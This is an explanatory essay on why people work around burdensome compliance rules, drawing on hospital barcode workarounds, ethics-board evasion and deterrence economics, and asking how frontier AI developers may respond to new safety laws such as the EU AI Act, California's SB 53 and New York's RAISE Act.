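# Workarounds to burdensome compliance rules, in medicine and in AI safety regulation

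## What workarounds are and which rules are at issue

A workaround is a way of getting a task done that bypasses a rule or an obstacle instead of complying with it or having it changed. Some of the best-studied cases come from hospitals. In hospitals that use barcodes to give out medicines, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and then the label on the medicine, and a computer checks both against the doctor's order before the patient takes anything. Some nurses keep a spare copy of the patient's barcode, on a sticker or a second wristband, and scan that instead. The medicine goes out on time and the computer records a match, but the scan no longer confirms who is receiving the medicine, so the nurse has to know which patient the barcode belongs to.

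Other burdensome rules lead to similar conduct. Researchers recast a study so that it needs no ethical review, clinicians share passwords, and firms arrange their products to fall outside a law. Since 2025, governments have begun to enforce detailed safety obligations on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies will also have to decide how to respond.

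### Workarounds and their neighbours

The nursing literature used the word "workaround" for years without agreeing on what it meant. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2013), in *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, reviewed 58 studies and found that only 17 defined it. They define a workaround as behaviour that may differ from the procedure an organisation prescribes or intends, and that gets past or temporarily fixes a hindrance so that the worker can reach a goal or reach it more easily. The worker must perceive the hindrance, but it need not be real. They exclude malicious violations and ordinary misconduct, so a nurse stealing morphine would not count.

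A workaround may be open or secret, and lawful or unlawful. Several narrower terms describe workarounds by these features, and more than one term can apply to the same act.

Evasion is breaking a rule and hiding the breach. Debono and colleagues reviewed a study of midwives in two British hospitals whose policy ruled out bottles of artificial milk for breastfed babies. Some midwives secretly gave bottles at night and called each one a "special" cup feed, because the policy allowed cup feeding.

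Avoidance means arranging matters so that a rule does not apply, without breaking it. For example, a researcher who wants to study old hospital records can ask the hospital to remove whatever identifies the patients before handing the records over. American regulations treat a study as research on people only if the researcher deals with people directly or obtains information that identifies them, so this study needs no ethical approval. Removing the identifying information also protects the patients' privacy, which is much of what the rule was for.

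The case is less clear when a hospital team compares two ways of running a ward, labels the project "quality improvement" and later publishes it as a finding for other hospitals to use. The regulations define research as work designed to produce generalisable knowledge, which excludes a project meant only to improve one hospital's service. The team can argue that its project is not research, but the patients then get none of the protection that the rule exists to give them. Writers on tax coined the word "avoision" for such conduct between avoidance and evasion, which is arguably lawful but defeats the law's purpose.

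Box-ticking means producing the documents or signatures that a rule requires without doing what they certify. *Workarounds* (Deutsch, 2017) describes a case that hospital staff reported to Pennsylvania's patient-safety authority. A nurse took a high-risk medicine to a patient in isolation and found that part of its barcode was missing. The nurse gave the medicine, then went back to the store and scanned an undamaged package to complete the record. Only then did the scanner indicate that it was the wrong medicine for the patient. Using a spare barcode is also box-ticking, because it records a check on the patient that nobody made.

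Requesting an exemption differs from all of these because the person asks someone with authority to lift the requirement. In another of the Pennsylvania reports, a scanner rejected a barcode as invalid. The nurse called the pharmacy, which found that the drug was not on the hospital's standard list, approved an override and asked for a report of the event. Because the nurse got permission first and the hospital learned that its system had a gap, this case is better kept separate from workarounds, although Deutsch counts it as one.

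These distinctions affect what evidence can show. A survey of whether clinicians ever bend the rules may count every kind of conduct described here, including the harmless kinds. An auditor who reads only the records will miss successful evasion and box-ticking, because both leave the paperwork in order.

### Burden, detail and strictness

People who complain about heavy regulation tend to conflate several properties of a rule. Its compliance burden is the time, money, delay and lost opportunity it imposes on the person bound by it. Its detail is how much it spells out. Lawyers contrast a rule in the narrow sense, which specifies exactly what to do, with a standard, which sets an aim and leaves the means to judgement. Its strictness is how much it forbids and how few exceptions it allows.

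A short rule can take a lot of time or money to follow. The rule that no study on people may begin until a committee has approved it fits on one line, but it can delay a research team for months. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is one page long. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*, each company commits to controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor to assess them and an independent board committee to oversee all of this. Following the accord will cost a company a good deal of money, though there is no penalty for failing to follow it.

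A long rule, on the other hand, can be easy to follow. For hospitals that want to make records anonymous, American privacy law lists eighteen kinds of identifier to remove, including telephone numbers, vehicle licence plates and any date more exact than a year. The list is tediously specific, but a computer program can do most of the removal when the records are stored in neat columns. A strict rule can also be easy to follow. The European Union bans the use of AI for social scoring outright, as the European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out, but the ban places no burden on companies that had no plans to do this.

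If people work around rules because the rules are burdensome, shortening a statute will change little unless the shorter text is also less burdensome to follow. If they do it because the rules are strict, simpler forms will not help much either. Penalties and the chance of getting caught are separate factors, since a rule that is easy to follow may carry a ruinous fine and a burdensome one may carry none.

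### The medical rules

An ethics board is a committee that must approve research on people before it starts. In the United States it is called an institutional review board, or IRB. The main federal regulation, the Common Rule, covers research that federal agencies conduct or support, and the Food and Drug Administration applies similar rules to trials of drugs and devices. A board has at least five members, including someone who is not a scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Before approving a study, it must find that the design minimizes risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, that participants are chosen fairly and that the researchers will seek informed consent. A single experienced member can give some low-risk studies a quicker review, and others, including many surveys, are exempt.

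Informed consent means that people agree to take part in a study after learning what it involves. The researcher has to explain the study's purpose, what will happen, the foreseeable risks and benefits, any alternative treatment, and the right to refuse or leave without penalty. The participant normally signs a form.

A board can waive consent under the Common Rule only if the study meets all of several conditions. The study must pose no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than people meet in daily life or in a routine examination. The board must also find that the study could not practicably go ahead without the waiver and, if it uses identifiable records, that it could not practicably use anonymous ones. The waiver must not harm the participants' rights or welfare, and where appropriate the researchers must inform them afterwards. The regulation does not define "practicably", so two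 boards can reach opposite decisions on the same proposal.

Confidentiality law governs what clinicians do with the patient information they hold. In the United States, the general law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), which binds health insurers and most hospitals and doctors. Its privacy rule lets them share a patient's information without the patient's permission for treatment, payment and running the service. Most other sharing needs the patient's written authorisation or must fit a listed exception. When the purpose isn't treatment, staff should generally share only the minimum necessary. A companion security rule requires each user of an electronic record system to have a separate identity so that the hospital can trace who did what, which it can't do reliably when staff share a password.

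Addiction treatment records fall under a stricter regulation, 42 CFR Part 2, which applies to programmes with federal assistance. Outside emergencies and a few other exceptions, such a programme needs the patient's written consent even to tell another doctor treating the same person. The rule is meant to keep people from avoiding treatment for fear that the record could reach the police or an employer. A 2024 amendment, which programmes had to follow by February 2026, made consent simpler by letting one signature cover all future sharing for treatment, payment and operations.

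### What frontier developers must do

AI developers wrote safety frameworks voluntarily before the laws were passed. A safety framework states which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The capabilities include help with making biological weapons and skill at cyberattacks, and the promised responses range from tighter security to withholding a model. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. Legislators have since built on these documents, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on regulating frontier models by having developers implement and publish such frameworks.

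The European Union's AI Act is the most demanding of the laws now in force. It places duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, the versatile kind that underlies chatbots and AI agents. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the basic duties: document the model, supply information to the authorities and to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act identifies partly by the computing power used to train them, must also evaluate those models, reduce risks of large-scale harm such as chemical or biological incidents and loss of control, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

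These duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not punish breaches until 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with yearly sales of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The postponement of the Act's "high-risk" rules to December 2027 and August 2028 concerns uses of AI such as sorting job applications, and does not change the duties on general-purpose models.

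The Act states many of these duties broadly, so the Commission offers a voluntary Code of Practice that fills in the detail. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign is still bound by the Act and must show compliance another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, as Soares (2026) notes in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign any part of the Code.

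That chapter runs to 40 pages. It requires the company to maintain an up-to-date safety framework and calls for independent outside evaluators, which the Act does not require. The Decoder's opinion piece *The EU’s AI Act pushes transparency but could overwhelm developers with paperwork* (2025) called the Code a case study in overregulation and predicted that development would slow to a crawl. The piece appeared a year before enforcement began and doesn't estimate what compliance costs, so it is better evidence of critics' reaction to the Code than of the actual burden.

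California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. Its heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* summarises these duties as publishing and maintaining a safety framework, protecting whistleblowers and reporting critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Developers must also follow their published frameworks, but they write these themselves and may weaken them later if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A company that finds its own commitment too burdensome can therefore lawfully change it, so it has less need of a workaround than a nurse working under a hospital's barcode policy.

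New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 developers are still preparing for it. The final text, which the governor signed in March 2026, borrows several of California's definitions, including the revenue threshold. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* reports that the act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that all frontier developers must report incidents and produce a basic report on each new model. Large developers must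 also register with the state, publish a framework, review it at least once a year and submit regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A similar Illinois law takes effect on the same day and also requires independent audits.

Congress has passed no comparable statute, and developers' cooperation with the federal government has so far been voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 set up a process for developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The companies that signed the White House accord have since agreed to hire their outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers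 of AI accord on Thursday*.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before Congress in December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR would require approval before a model's release. SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies, make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. FRONTIER, by contrast, would set no binding federal safety standards.

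### The question

Whether AI developers would respond to detailed safety obligations as clinicians and researchers have responded to theirs depends on why people go around rules. There are three main explanations. On the burden view, people evade oversight because it burdens them too much and because they think its decision-making process is unfair. On the deterrence view, they evade it when they stand to gain and expect weak enforcement. On the misfit view, they go around rules that do not fit their work.

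## The view that burdensome and unfair oversight breeds evasion

An influential version of the burden view concerns ethics boards. In *The IRB paradox*, the American psychologists Patricia Keith-Spiegel and Gerald Koocher (2005) argued that a board's "excessive protective zeal" may encourage some researchers to deceive it. Keith-Spiegel once chaired the American Psychological Association's ethics committee, and Koocher was the association's president in 2006. They were not asking boards to stop protecting participants, but thought researchers would comply more willingly with the protections if boards treated them fairly.

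### How a grievance turns into deceit

Keith-Spiegel and Koocher took their explanation from organisational justice theory, a body of workplace research. It predicts that employees will misbehave more when they see the system they work under as unfair, arbitrary or biased. In an interview, *Over regulating can put subjects at risk* (2006), Keith-Spiegel divided fairness into three parts. Procedural justice means that a board decides consistently and accurately and gives researchers a voice. Interactional justice means respectful treatment, and informational justice means a full explanation of the decision. The psychologists' grant proposal, which Grantome reproduces, also mentions distributive justice, the fairness of the outcome. A researcher can still accept an unfavourable decision if the board was fair in the other three ways.

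When a board turns down a study or demands changes without giving reasons, the researcher cannot tell a sound objection from a whim, and loses respect for the board's judgement. One of Keith-Spiegel's colleagues had a board that delivered bad news by form letter, with an X in a box marked "Disapproved". Researchers who would think it wrong to lie to a competent board can come to see lying as self-defence when the board seems arrogant or incompetent. The temptation is stronger when they have more at stake. Keith-Spiegel thinks that researchers see their work as part of who they are. Koocher, in a companion interview, *Fairness and common sense can ease tensions* (2006), recalled an administrator's sympathy for investigators who run large labs and fear laying people off if the funding stops. Deceit is also fairly safe, because a board knows a study mainly through the researcher's own description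 of it. Keith-Spiegel and Koocher expected boards to detect intentional deception only rarely.

Researchers can evade oversight and still accept research ethics. According to *The Ethics Police?*, researchers generally accept the rationale for ethical oversight but often feel that boards dwell on unimportant details. They also have few ways to challenge a decision, since under the Common Rule no official at the institution may approve a study that the board has rejected.

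A review board can defuse a dispute by listening to the researchers' evidence. Koocher once wanted to ask seriously ill adolescents, "Do you ever worry about dying?" A doctor on the board objected that nobody could ask children such a thing, and other members began to doubt the question too. Koocher's team replied that researchers elsewhere had asked hundreds of young people the same question without reporting any ill effects, and the board let the study go ahead. If the members had refused to hear this evidence, the team would have had a blocked study and a reason to think the board incompetent.

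### The incidents and the survey

Keith-Spiegel became interested in ethics boards after hearing stories about social and behavioural researchers who got around them. One researcher, who considered her board unresponsive and arrogant, collected most of her data as ordinary classwork and homework. When she found something interesting, she asked the board for permission to use data already collected for non-research purposes. This is avoision, because each step looks permissible but the students never had the chance to refuse to take part in research.

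After several quarrels with his board over points he thought picky, another investigator began submitting elaborate protocols that he knew would bore their readers, and he distorted or left out whatever the board might object to. A third thought his board's consent requirements too strict and simply stopped submitting his studies, risking that someone would notice he had published without approval. Koocher's interview describes a researcher who routinely began collecting data before approval because the reviews took too long, and an investigator who lost two appeals and then submitted a paper for publication anyway, using contrived data and reporting that his procedures conformed to the board's demands.

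The two psychologists also mailed more than 1,000 copies of an anonymous survey to people named in a federal database of funded biomedical research and to psychologists from a scientific association. The survey asked for no identifying details beyond gender and age. Koocher put the number of replies at between 400 and 600. Some recipients telephoned to tell their stories, and the 2005 article includes adapted versions of such accounts. In a related 2006 article, based on a national sample of federally funded investigators, Keith-Spiegel and Koocher reported that qualities related to fairness came first among the things researchers wanted from a board, and protecting participants came seventh.

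The replies show that researchers care a great deal about fair treatment, and the stories show that some deceive their boards, but not how many. People who telephone a survey team to describe a quarrel are unlikely to be typical, and their stories leave out researchers who felt wronged but complied and those who cheated without having a complaint. Keith-Spiegel thought the more extreme conduct was probably rarer in biomedical research, where participants face greater risks and misconduct is more likely to be discovered.

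Resentment of boards also varies from place to place. *Performance of IRBs in China* reports that researchers there rated their actual boards 5.79 on average for procedural justice and an ideal board 6.23. The boards' employees rated the actual boards slightly lower, at 5.71.

### When the rules themselves are too heavy

The stories mix complaints about delay with complaints about discourtesy and secrecy, and the two call for different remedies. The researcher who started early was reacting to delay, and she might have done the same if the board had been courteous but just as slow. Keith-Spiegel's recommendations mostly address discourtesy and secrecy: boards should publish the procedure, explain rejections in writing, show respect, and let rejected applicants address them. These changes require few resources, but they don't shorten the review.

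In *More Than Cheating* (2012), Ryan Spellecy and Thomas May, two bioethicists who had served on ethics boards, focus on the burden of oversight. They list the reasons that clinical researchers give for non-compliance: slow reviews, unreasonable requirements, changes that threaten a study's design, and confusion about which studies need review. They cite a review of 43 studies which found that American boards differ in how they apply the regulations, how long they take and what they decide. In one case, the people running a trial at several hospitals withdrew it from a board that was about to reject it. A rejection would have obliged them to inform the other boards.

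Spellecy and May draw a stronger conclusion than Keith-Spiegel and Koocher. They argue that if widespread cheating reflects unreasonable burdens, the system's lack of legitimacy may be partly to blame. They start from a principle few people would dispute, that nobody can be obliged to follow a requirement that is contradictory or that they have no way of knowing. They also draw on a more controversial idea, that a system of rules is legitimate partly because the people it binds accept it. Taken alone, that idea would mean that enough speeding drivers could make a sensible speed limit illegitimate. Spellecy and May say explicitly that they do not condone cheating, and their practical proposal does not depend on the controversial idea. They want boards to presume that a consent form is adequate and to demand changes only when they can show a need. Minor wording changes are by far the most common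 revision that boards require, so the presumption could save a good deal of work without removing a protection.

Other burdens are smaller but more numerous. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2020) quotes Barry Bozeman and Jan Youtie, who study public administration, on the rules attached to federal research grants. They call most of these rules "vexing, not life-altering", but think they add up to death by a thousand ten-minute tasks. The National Science Board, which oversees the US National Science Foundation, reported a consensus that some requirements interfere with science more than the need for accountability, transparency and safety justifies.

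*Death by a Thousand 10-Minute Tasks* (Bozeman, Youtie and Jung, 2021) examines a "Rules Response" model using interviews with 116 university researchers who held National Science Foundation awards. In the model, someone is asked to comply with a rule. The effort of complying is the administrative burden. The rule is also red tape if that effort does little for the rule's purpose. The person then complies, appeals, bends the rule, breaks it or works around it.

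Suppose a university requires three price quotes for any equipment, and a researcher needs a $300 pump by Friday. The researcher can comply by collecting three quotes, or appeal by asking the purchasing office for an exception. Getting one quote and knowingly skipping the other two is rule bending, which Bozeman and colleagues define as obeying part of a rule while ignoring or altering the rest. Ordering the pump with no quotes at all is rule breaking. In a workaround, the researcher finds an unsanctioned route to the goal, perhaps by getting the lab next door to order the pump and giving it supplies in return. This definition of "workaround" is narrower than one that includes lawful avoidance, because the person has to ignore what the rule requires.

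The model relates the choice of response to the burden and to red tape, but the person's aim also matters. Bozeman and colleagues call a response a workaround only when someone deliberately pursues an objective that they think the rule serves badly. They therefore expect workarounds to be more calculated than rule bending and less likely to be one-offs. The objective may be personal convenience, a client's interest, or the good of the organisation, as when staff ignore a rule that they consider outdated or harmful.

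People may therefore work around a burdensome rule even when they don't feel unfairly treated. The model may also explain why small burdens seldom lead to reform. If a form takes ten minutes to fill in and an afternoon to appeal, hardly anyone will appeal, and the office that issued the form will not learn that it is useless.

The political scientists Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan made a similar case about business regulation in *Going by the Book* (1982), which was reviewed in the essay *The Politics of "Regulatory Unreasonableness"* (1983). They call a requirement unreasonable when following it at a particular site would not bring the intended benefit, or would cost far more than the benefit is worth. General rules make such cases unavoidable because legislators cannot foresee every workplace. An inspector who cites every deviation makes the problem worse. Managers who had been trying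 to run a safe plant feel that the inspector is treating them as crooks, so they volunteer less information and do only the minimum the rules require. Bardach and Kagan wanted inspectors to have more discretion to overlook harmless breaches.

Their remedy works only if most firms are willing to comply. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* groups their book with studies of cooperative enforcement, which assumes a willingness to obey legitimate laws. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey as long as the evaders got caught. *Building Better Compliance* questions whether these shares hold for every industry and period. If few firms in an industry are willing to comply, an inspector's leniency mainly benefits the unwilling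 ones.

*Formalization and consistency heighten organizational rule following* (Borry et al., 2018) links formal rules and consistent application to more rule following. This fits Spellecy and May's complaint about inconsistent board decisions, but it counts against blaming evasion on the mere existence of written procedures. The burden view does not imply that people will obey written rules less than unwritten ones.

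### The same argument about AI developers

Writers on AI risk made this argument years before any government regulated frontier developers. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed proposals for preventing disasters from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of tasks. One was to set up review boards for AGI research, modeled on university ethics boards, with measures ranging from supervision to a complete ban.

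Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that AGI regulation needs support from the people it binds. They wrote that it may prove ineffective if developers follow only the letter of the law while privately regarding all regulations as "annoying hindrances" and fears about AGI as overblown. They concluded that regulation might require persuading not only governments but also the much larger group of people working in the field. They also reported a similar argument that people would sabotage mass surveillance meant to find secret AI projects if it intruded too far on their privacy. They still generally supported regulation, because an arms race to build AGI seemed to them one of the worst possible outcomes.

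Sotala and Yampolskiy's warning differs from Keith-Spiegel and Koocher's because it concerns developers who do not believe in the danger. The aggrieved researchers in the ethics-board stories could resent the board and still accept that participants need protection. Polite officials and prompt decisions would do little to change the developers' minds, but evidence of the danger might.

Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, treated the reaction of AI researchers as the main uncertainty. Baum distinguished extrinsic measures, which impose constraints or incentives from outside, from intrinsic measures, which encourage researchers to want to build beneficial AI. The success of an extrinsic measure can depend on how the people subject to it react. Laws that require owners to clean up after their dogs generally succeed with hardly any enforcement,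 but a constitutional amendment against burning the American flag might lead to more flag burning, because the act would become a protest against censorship.

Baum explained that the examples come from other areas because there had been little research on promoting beneficial AI. They show that both reactions are possible, but not which one AI researchers would have. The flag example is also a conjecture, since the United States has never adopted such an amendment.

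Later surveys of the field repeated the argument, but the repetition adds no new evidence about what developers do. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a risk that regulation will backfire and make AI researchers look for ways around it. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) suggests that developers alienated by stronger or misguided rules may find ways to be less observable.

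*Exploring the Impact of Rewards on Developers' Proactive AI Accountability Behavior* (2024) proposes a more precise psychological mechanism, in which sanctions reduce developers' intrinsic motivation, their willingness to do something for its own sake, and rewards increase it. More intrinsically motivated developers should then do more than the rules require. The paper recommends bug bounties, which pay people for finding and reporting flaws. Its proposition is at least testable, because a company could compare teams that work under sanctions with teams that work under rewards.

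### Cause or excuse

The claim that resentment leads to deceit is the weakest part of the argument. Someone who wanted to skip a review anyway, to save time or get a publication, has a motive to call the board unfair afterwards. That person would tell much the same story as a researcher the board really had provoked.

Some of the evidence fits the less flattering explanation. BioEdge's *Frustration can lead scientists into temptation* reports Keith-Spiegel's view that some researchers expect a board to rubber-stamp their plans. To them, almost any serious review will seem unfair. Koocher conceded that there are always "a few arrogant apples in the barrel", though he thought that most angry researchers were reacting to delay, ambiguous feedback or groundless objections. The case of the contrived data is harder to blame on a board. Being wronged by a board might explain why someone would run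 a forbidden study in secret, but it gives no reason to send a journal invented results, whereas the wish for a publication does.

Keith-Spiegel's vignette study provides better evidence that fairness matters. Researchers read about an investigator whose study a board had turned down. The board had treated him fairly in some versions and unfairly in others, and he then committed one of several kinds of scientific misconduct. Those who read the unfair versions sympathized with him much more, although they still disagreed with what he did.

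Because the board's conduct differed between the versions, the result does not depend on an offender's account of his own motives. But it concerns sympathy for a fictional colleague, and people can sympathise with someone who cheats without cheating themselves. At most, it suggests an indirect effect. Colleagues who sympathise may be slower to report what they know, which makes deceit safer.

An excuse can also help cause evasion. The criminologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza argued in 1957 that offenders often believe in the rules they break and must first overcome their own objections, which they can do by condemning the people who would condemn them. On this account, a researcher may want to evade review for selfish reasons but hold back until the board does something outrageous. Fairer treatment would then take away the excuse and reduce evasion even though the selfish motive remained,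 but only among people who need an excuse.

To separate these possibilities, a study would have to vary how fairly people are treated, keep what they stand to gain the same, and record what they do. A bad outcome after a new rule does not show that resentment caused it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* presents a mathematical model in which one company builds a general-purpose AI system, and specialist companies adapt it and share the revenue. A weak safety standard that falls mainly on the specialists can backfire without any resentment, since the companies in the model respond only to costs and revenue.

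The ethics-board stories are ambiguous in the same way, because Keith-Spiegel and Koocher themselves give low detection as part of their explanation. *Building Better Compliance* predicts more resistance when breaches are hard to detect and requirements are especially burdensome. Both conditions held for the investigator who buried his board in dull protocols, so his conduct alone doesn't show whether he would have done the same to a board he respected.

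## The view that evasion follows from gain and weak enforcement

On the deterrence view, the investigator who overwhelmed his board with dull protocols need not have resented it, because hiding the awkward parts of a study can save months of argument at little risk. He would have had the same reasons to do it if the board had been courteous but just as demanding and just as easy to fool.

The standard version of this view comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay the American economist Gary Becker first published in 1968. Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. Offenders may have the same motives as other people but more to gain or less to lose. He meant the analysis to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery.

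### The model and a worked example

In Becker's model, the number of offences a person commits depends on the chance of conviction, the punishment, and a catch-all variable that includes the person's lawful income and willingness to break the law. A simpler version describes a firm deciding whether to evade a rule. The firm evades when

B > pF + m

B is what the firm saves by not complying, p is the chance that it gets caught, and F is the total penalty, including lost reputation. The last term, m, is the cost to the firm, expressed in money, of acting against the scruples of the people who run it. A firm that evades saves B whether or not it gets caught, and pays pF in penalties on average.

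In an invented example, complying would cost a firm $2 million, the penalty is $1 million, the chance of getting caught is 0.3, and the managers have no scruples, so m is zero. The expected penalty is $300,000, so evasion leaves the firm $1.7 million better off on average. The table shows how this gain changes with burden and enforcement.

| Change | Saving (B) | Expected penalty (pF) | Average gain from evading |
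|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.0m | $0.3m | $1.7m |
| Halve the burden | $1.0m | $0.3m | $0.7m |
| Triple p to 0.9 | $2.0m | $0.9m | $1.1m |
| Raise F to $5m | $2.0m | $1.5m | $0.5m |
| Raise F to $7m | $2.0m | $2.1m | –$0.1m |
| Halve the burden and triple p | $1.0m | $0.9m | $0.1m |

Halving the burden reduces the firm's expected gain from evasion more than tripling the chance of detection does, but the firm still evades in both cases. Even certain detection would not stop it, since it would be paying $1 million to save $2 million. At the original chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed about $6.7 million before the firm complies. The ranking could change with other numbers. If the original penalty were $5 million, tripling the chance of detection alone would make the firm comply.

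Raising p has the same effect in this formula as raising F by the same proportion, but it costs more, because catching more offenders takes inspectors and courts, while a fine mostly moves money from one party to another. Becker showed that if offenders care only about the average result, the cheapest policy is a very small chance of a very large fine.

Real offenders don't seem to behave that way. *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024), a review by the psychologist Tom Tyler, reports that the certainty of punishment influences people most, followed by its speed and then its severity. Tyler cites an estimate that a risk below about 30% has little or no effect on behaviour. The risk that people perceive also matters. Publicity for a crackdown on drunk driving reduced the offence until drivers realised that the police were still unlikely to catch them. Most of this research concerns individuals, and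 a firm with a legal department may estimate its risks more accurately.

### Where the burden and deterrence views disagree

A lighter rule lowers B for every firm, whatever its managers think of the regulator. Both views predict that this will reduce evasion, so a finding that heavily burdened firms evade more doesn't favor either one. The views differ over m, which the burden view holds is lowered by unfair treatment from officials. Becker's catch-all variable can include conscience, and he noted that education might make people more law-abiding, but he did not connect the variable to how officials treat people.

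Suppose the managers in the example do have scruples, and m is $1.8 million. Evading now costs the firm $2.1 million on average, so it complies. If the regulator acts arbitrarily, angering the managers and lowering m to $0.9 million, evading costs only $1.2 million and the firm evades, even though the rule, the penalty and the chance of detection haven't changed.

Enforcement may also lower m. Tyler cites research suggesting that sanctions can crowd out people's own motives for doing the right thing, because a fine starts to look like a price. In the example with scruples, doubling the penalty adds $300,000 to the expected cost of evasion. If it also lowered m by more than $400,000, the firm would switch from complying to evading. Fair procedures may prevent this. In one study that Tyler describes, police trained in fair treatment saturated high-crime areas, and crime fell while residents'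 view of the police improved.

### Conduct that follows the chance of detection

Some of the best evidence for the deterrence view comes from air pollution, because the chance of detection varies while the rules stay the same. Many American monitoring sites measure soot and other fine particles only one day in six, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare those days with the rest. Particle pollution near the sites was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent readings had approached the legal limit, and almost vanished when the same county's air had recently been clean. Sites with daily monitoring showed no gap.

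The burden view cannot explain the six-day pattern, because resentment of the EPA does not rise and fall on that schedule. The polluters were not necessarily breaking a rule, since the limits apply to whole counties and the official readings determine whether a county meets them. Cities were 10% more likely to issue air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to coordinate the reductions. According to Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026), a later analysis by the EPA's inspector general similarly found that soot rose by about 4% when some daily monitors went offline, and by 9% at sites that take readings every third day.

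Taxpayers show the same sensitivity to detection. American employers withhold tax from wages and report those wages to the tax agency, the IRS. According to *IRS Estimates a $625 Billion Tax Gap*, by the budget research group CRFB, taxpayers misreported only 1% of such income in 2014–2016 and misreported a larger share of income where the IRS had less information. The IRS projects that Americans paid about 85% of their 2022 taxes voluntarily and on time, but that figure is a poor measure of honesty because employers withhold tax before workers receive their wages.

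### Obedience without enforcement

The deterrence view has more trouble explaining why many people obey rules that are seldom enforced. For the study behind Tyler, *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), interviewers telephoned 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984, and 804 of them again a year later, to ask about their views of the police and courts and how far they complied with the law. According to Tyler's summary in *Obeying the Law in America*, people's moral judgement of the law had the strongest influence on whether they obeyed it. Legitimacy, the belief that an authority is entitled to obedience, came second, and the perceived risk of punishment came last, so in the model's terms m mattered more than pF.

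Tyler describes other research that supports the idea that fair treatment raises m. Judges in a Chicago traffic court used to dismiss the cases of drivers who turned up. The drivers paid nothing, yet many were angry because they had wanted a hearing. In a 1997 study, people who felt the police had treated them fairly were more likely to obey the law over the next six months, when the police were mostly not watching.

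The Chicago survey relied on self-reports, and people who dislike admitting offences may also like to claim that they respect the law. It also covered everyday laws, where breaking a rule often saves very little. When B is the few dollars saved by not paying a parking meter, even a weak conscience can outweigh it. In a later review, Tyler accepts that deterrence works better against crimes with an economic motive.

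The main reply on behalf of the deterrence view is that firms under competition differ from individuals. A firm may save millions by evading a rule, and one whose managers have scruples may lose business to rivals whose managers don't. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, found this pressure in 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 private facilities in New York State. The law requires strict testing, but drivers want to pass, and a garage that passes them can keep their repair business for years.

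Facilities with more competitors nearby passed a higher share of cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Competition increased leniency most for the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate. New facilities, which had few customers and poor odds of survival, responded to competition with more leniency than established ones. Bennett and colleagues inferred the illegal leniency from pass rates instead of observing it directly, but they found that differences between the vehicles were very unlikely to explain the pattern. Unlike the driver at the parking meter, a garage owner in a crowded market loses customers by being honest.

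If firms calculate in this way, stronger enforcement should reduce corporate crime. The evidence that it does is mixed. CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a US Justice Department assessment, rates the practice "Ineffective", based on a 2014 review in which laws, punitive sanctions and regulatory policies each had no significant effect on offending by companies. In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey and colleagues (2016), whose team overlapped with that of the 2014 review, pooled 58 studies and found that regulatory policy did deter companies, though not in every type of study. Combinations of several measures had a consistent effect.

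These results count against the idea that passing a law or adding a fine is enough, but they are weaker evidence against the model. In the worked example, raising the penalty from $1 million to $5 million does not change what the firm does. Many of the studies also compare companies at a single point in time. Regulators may concentrate on the industries that offend most, which would hide some of the benefit of enforcement.

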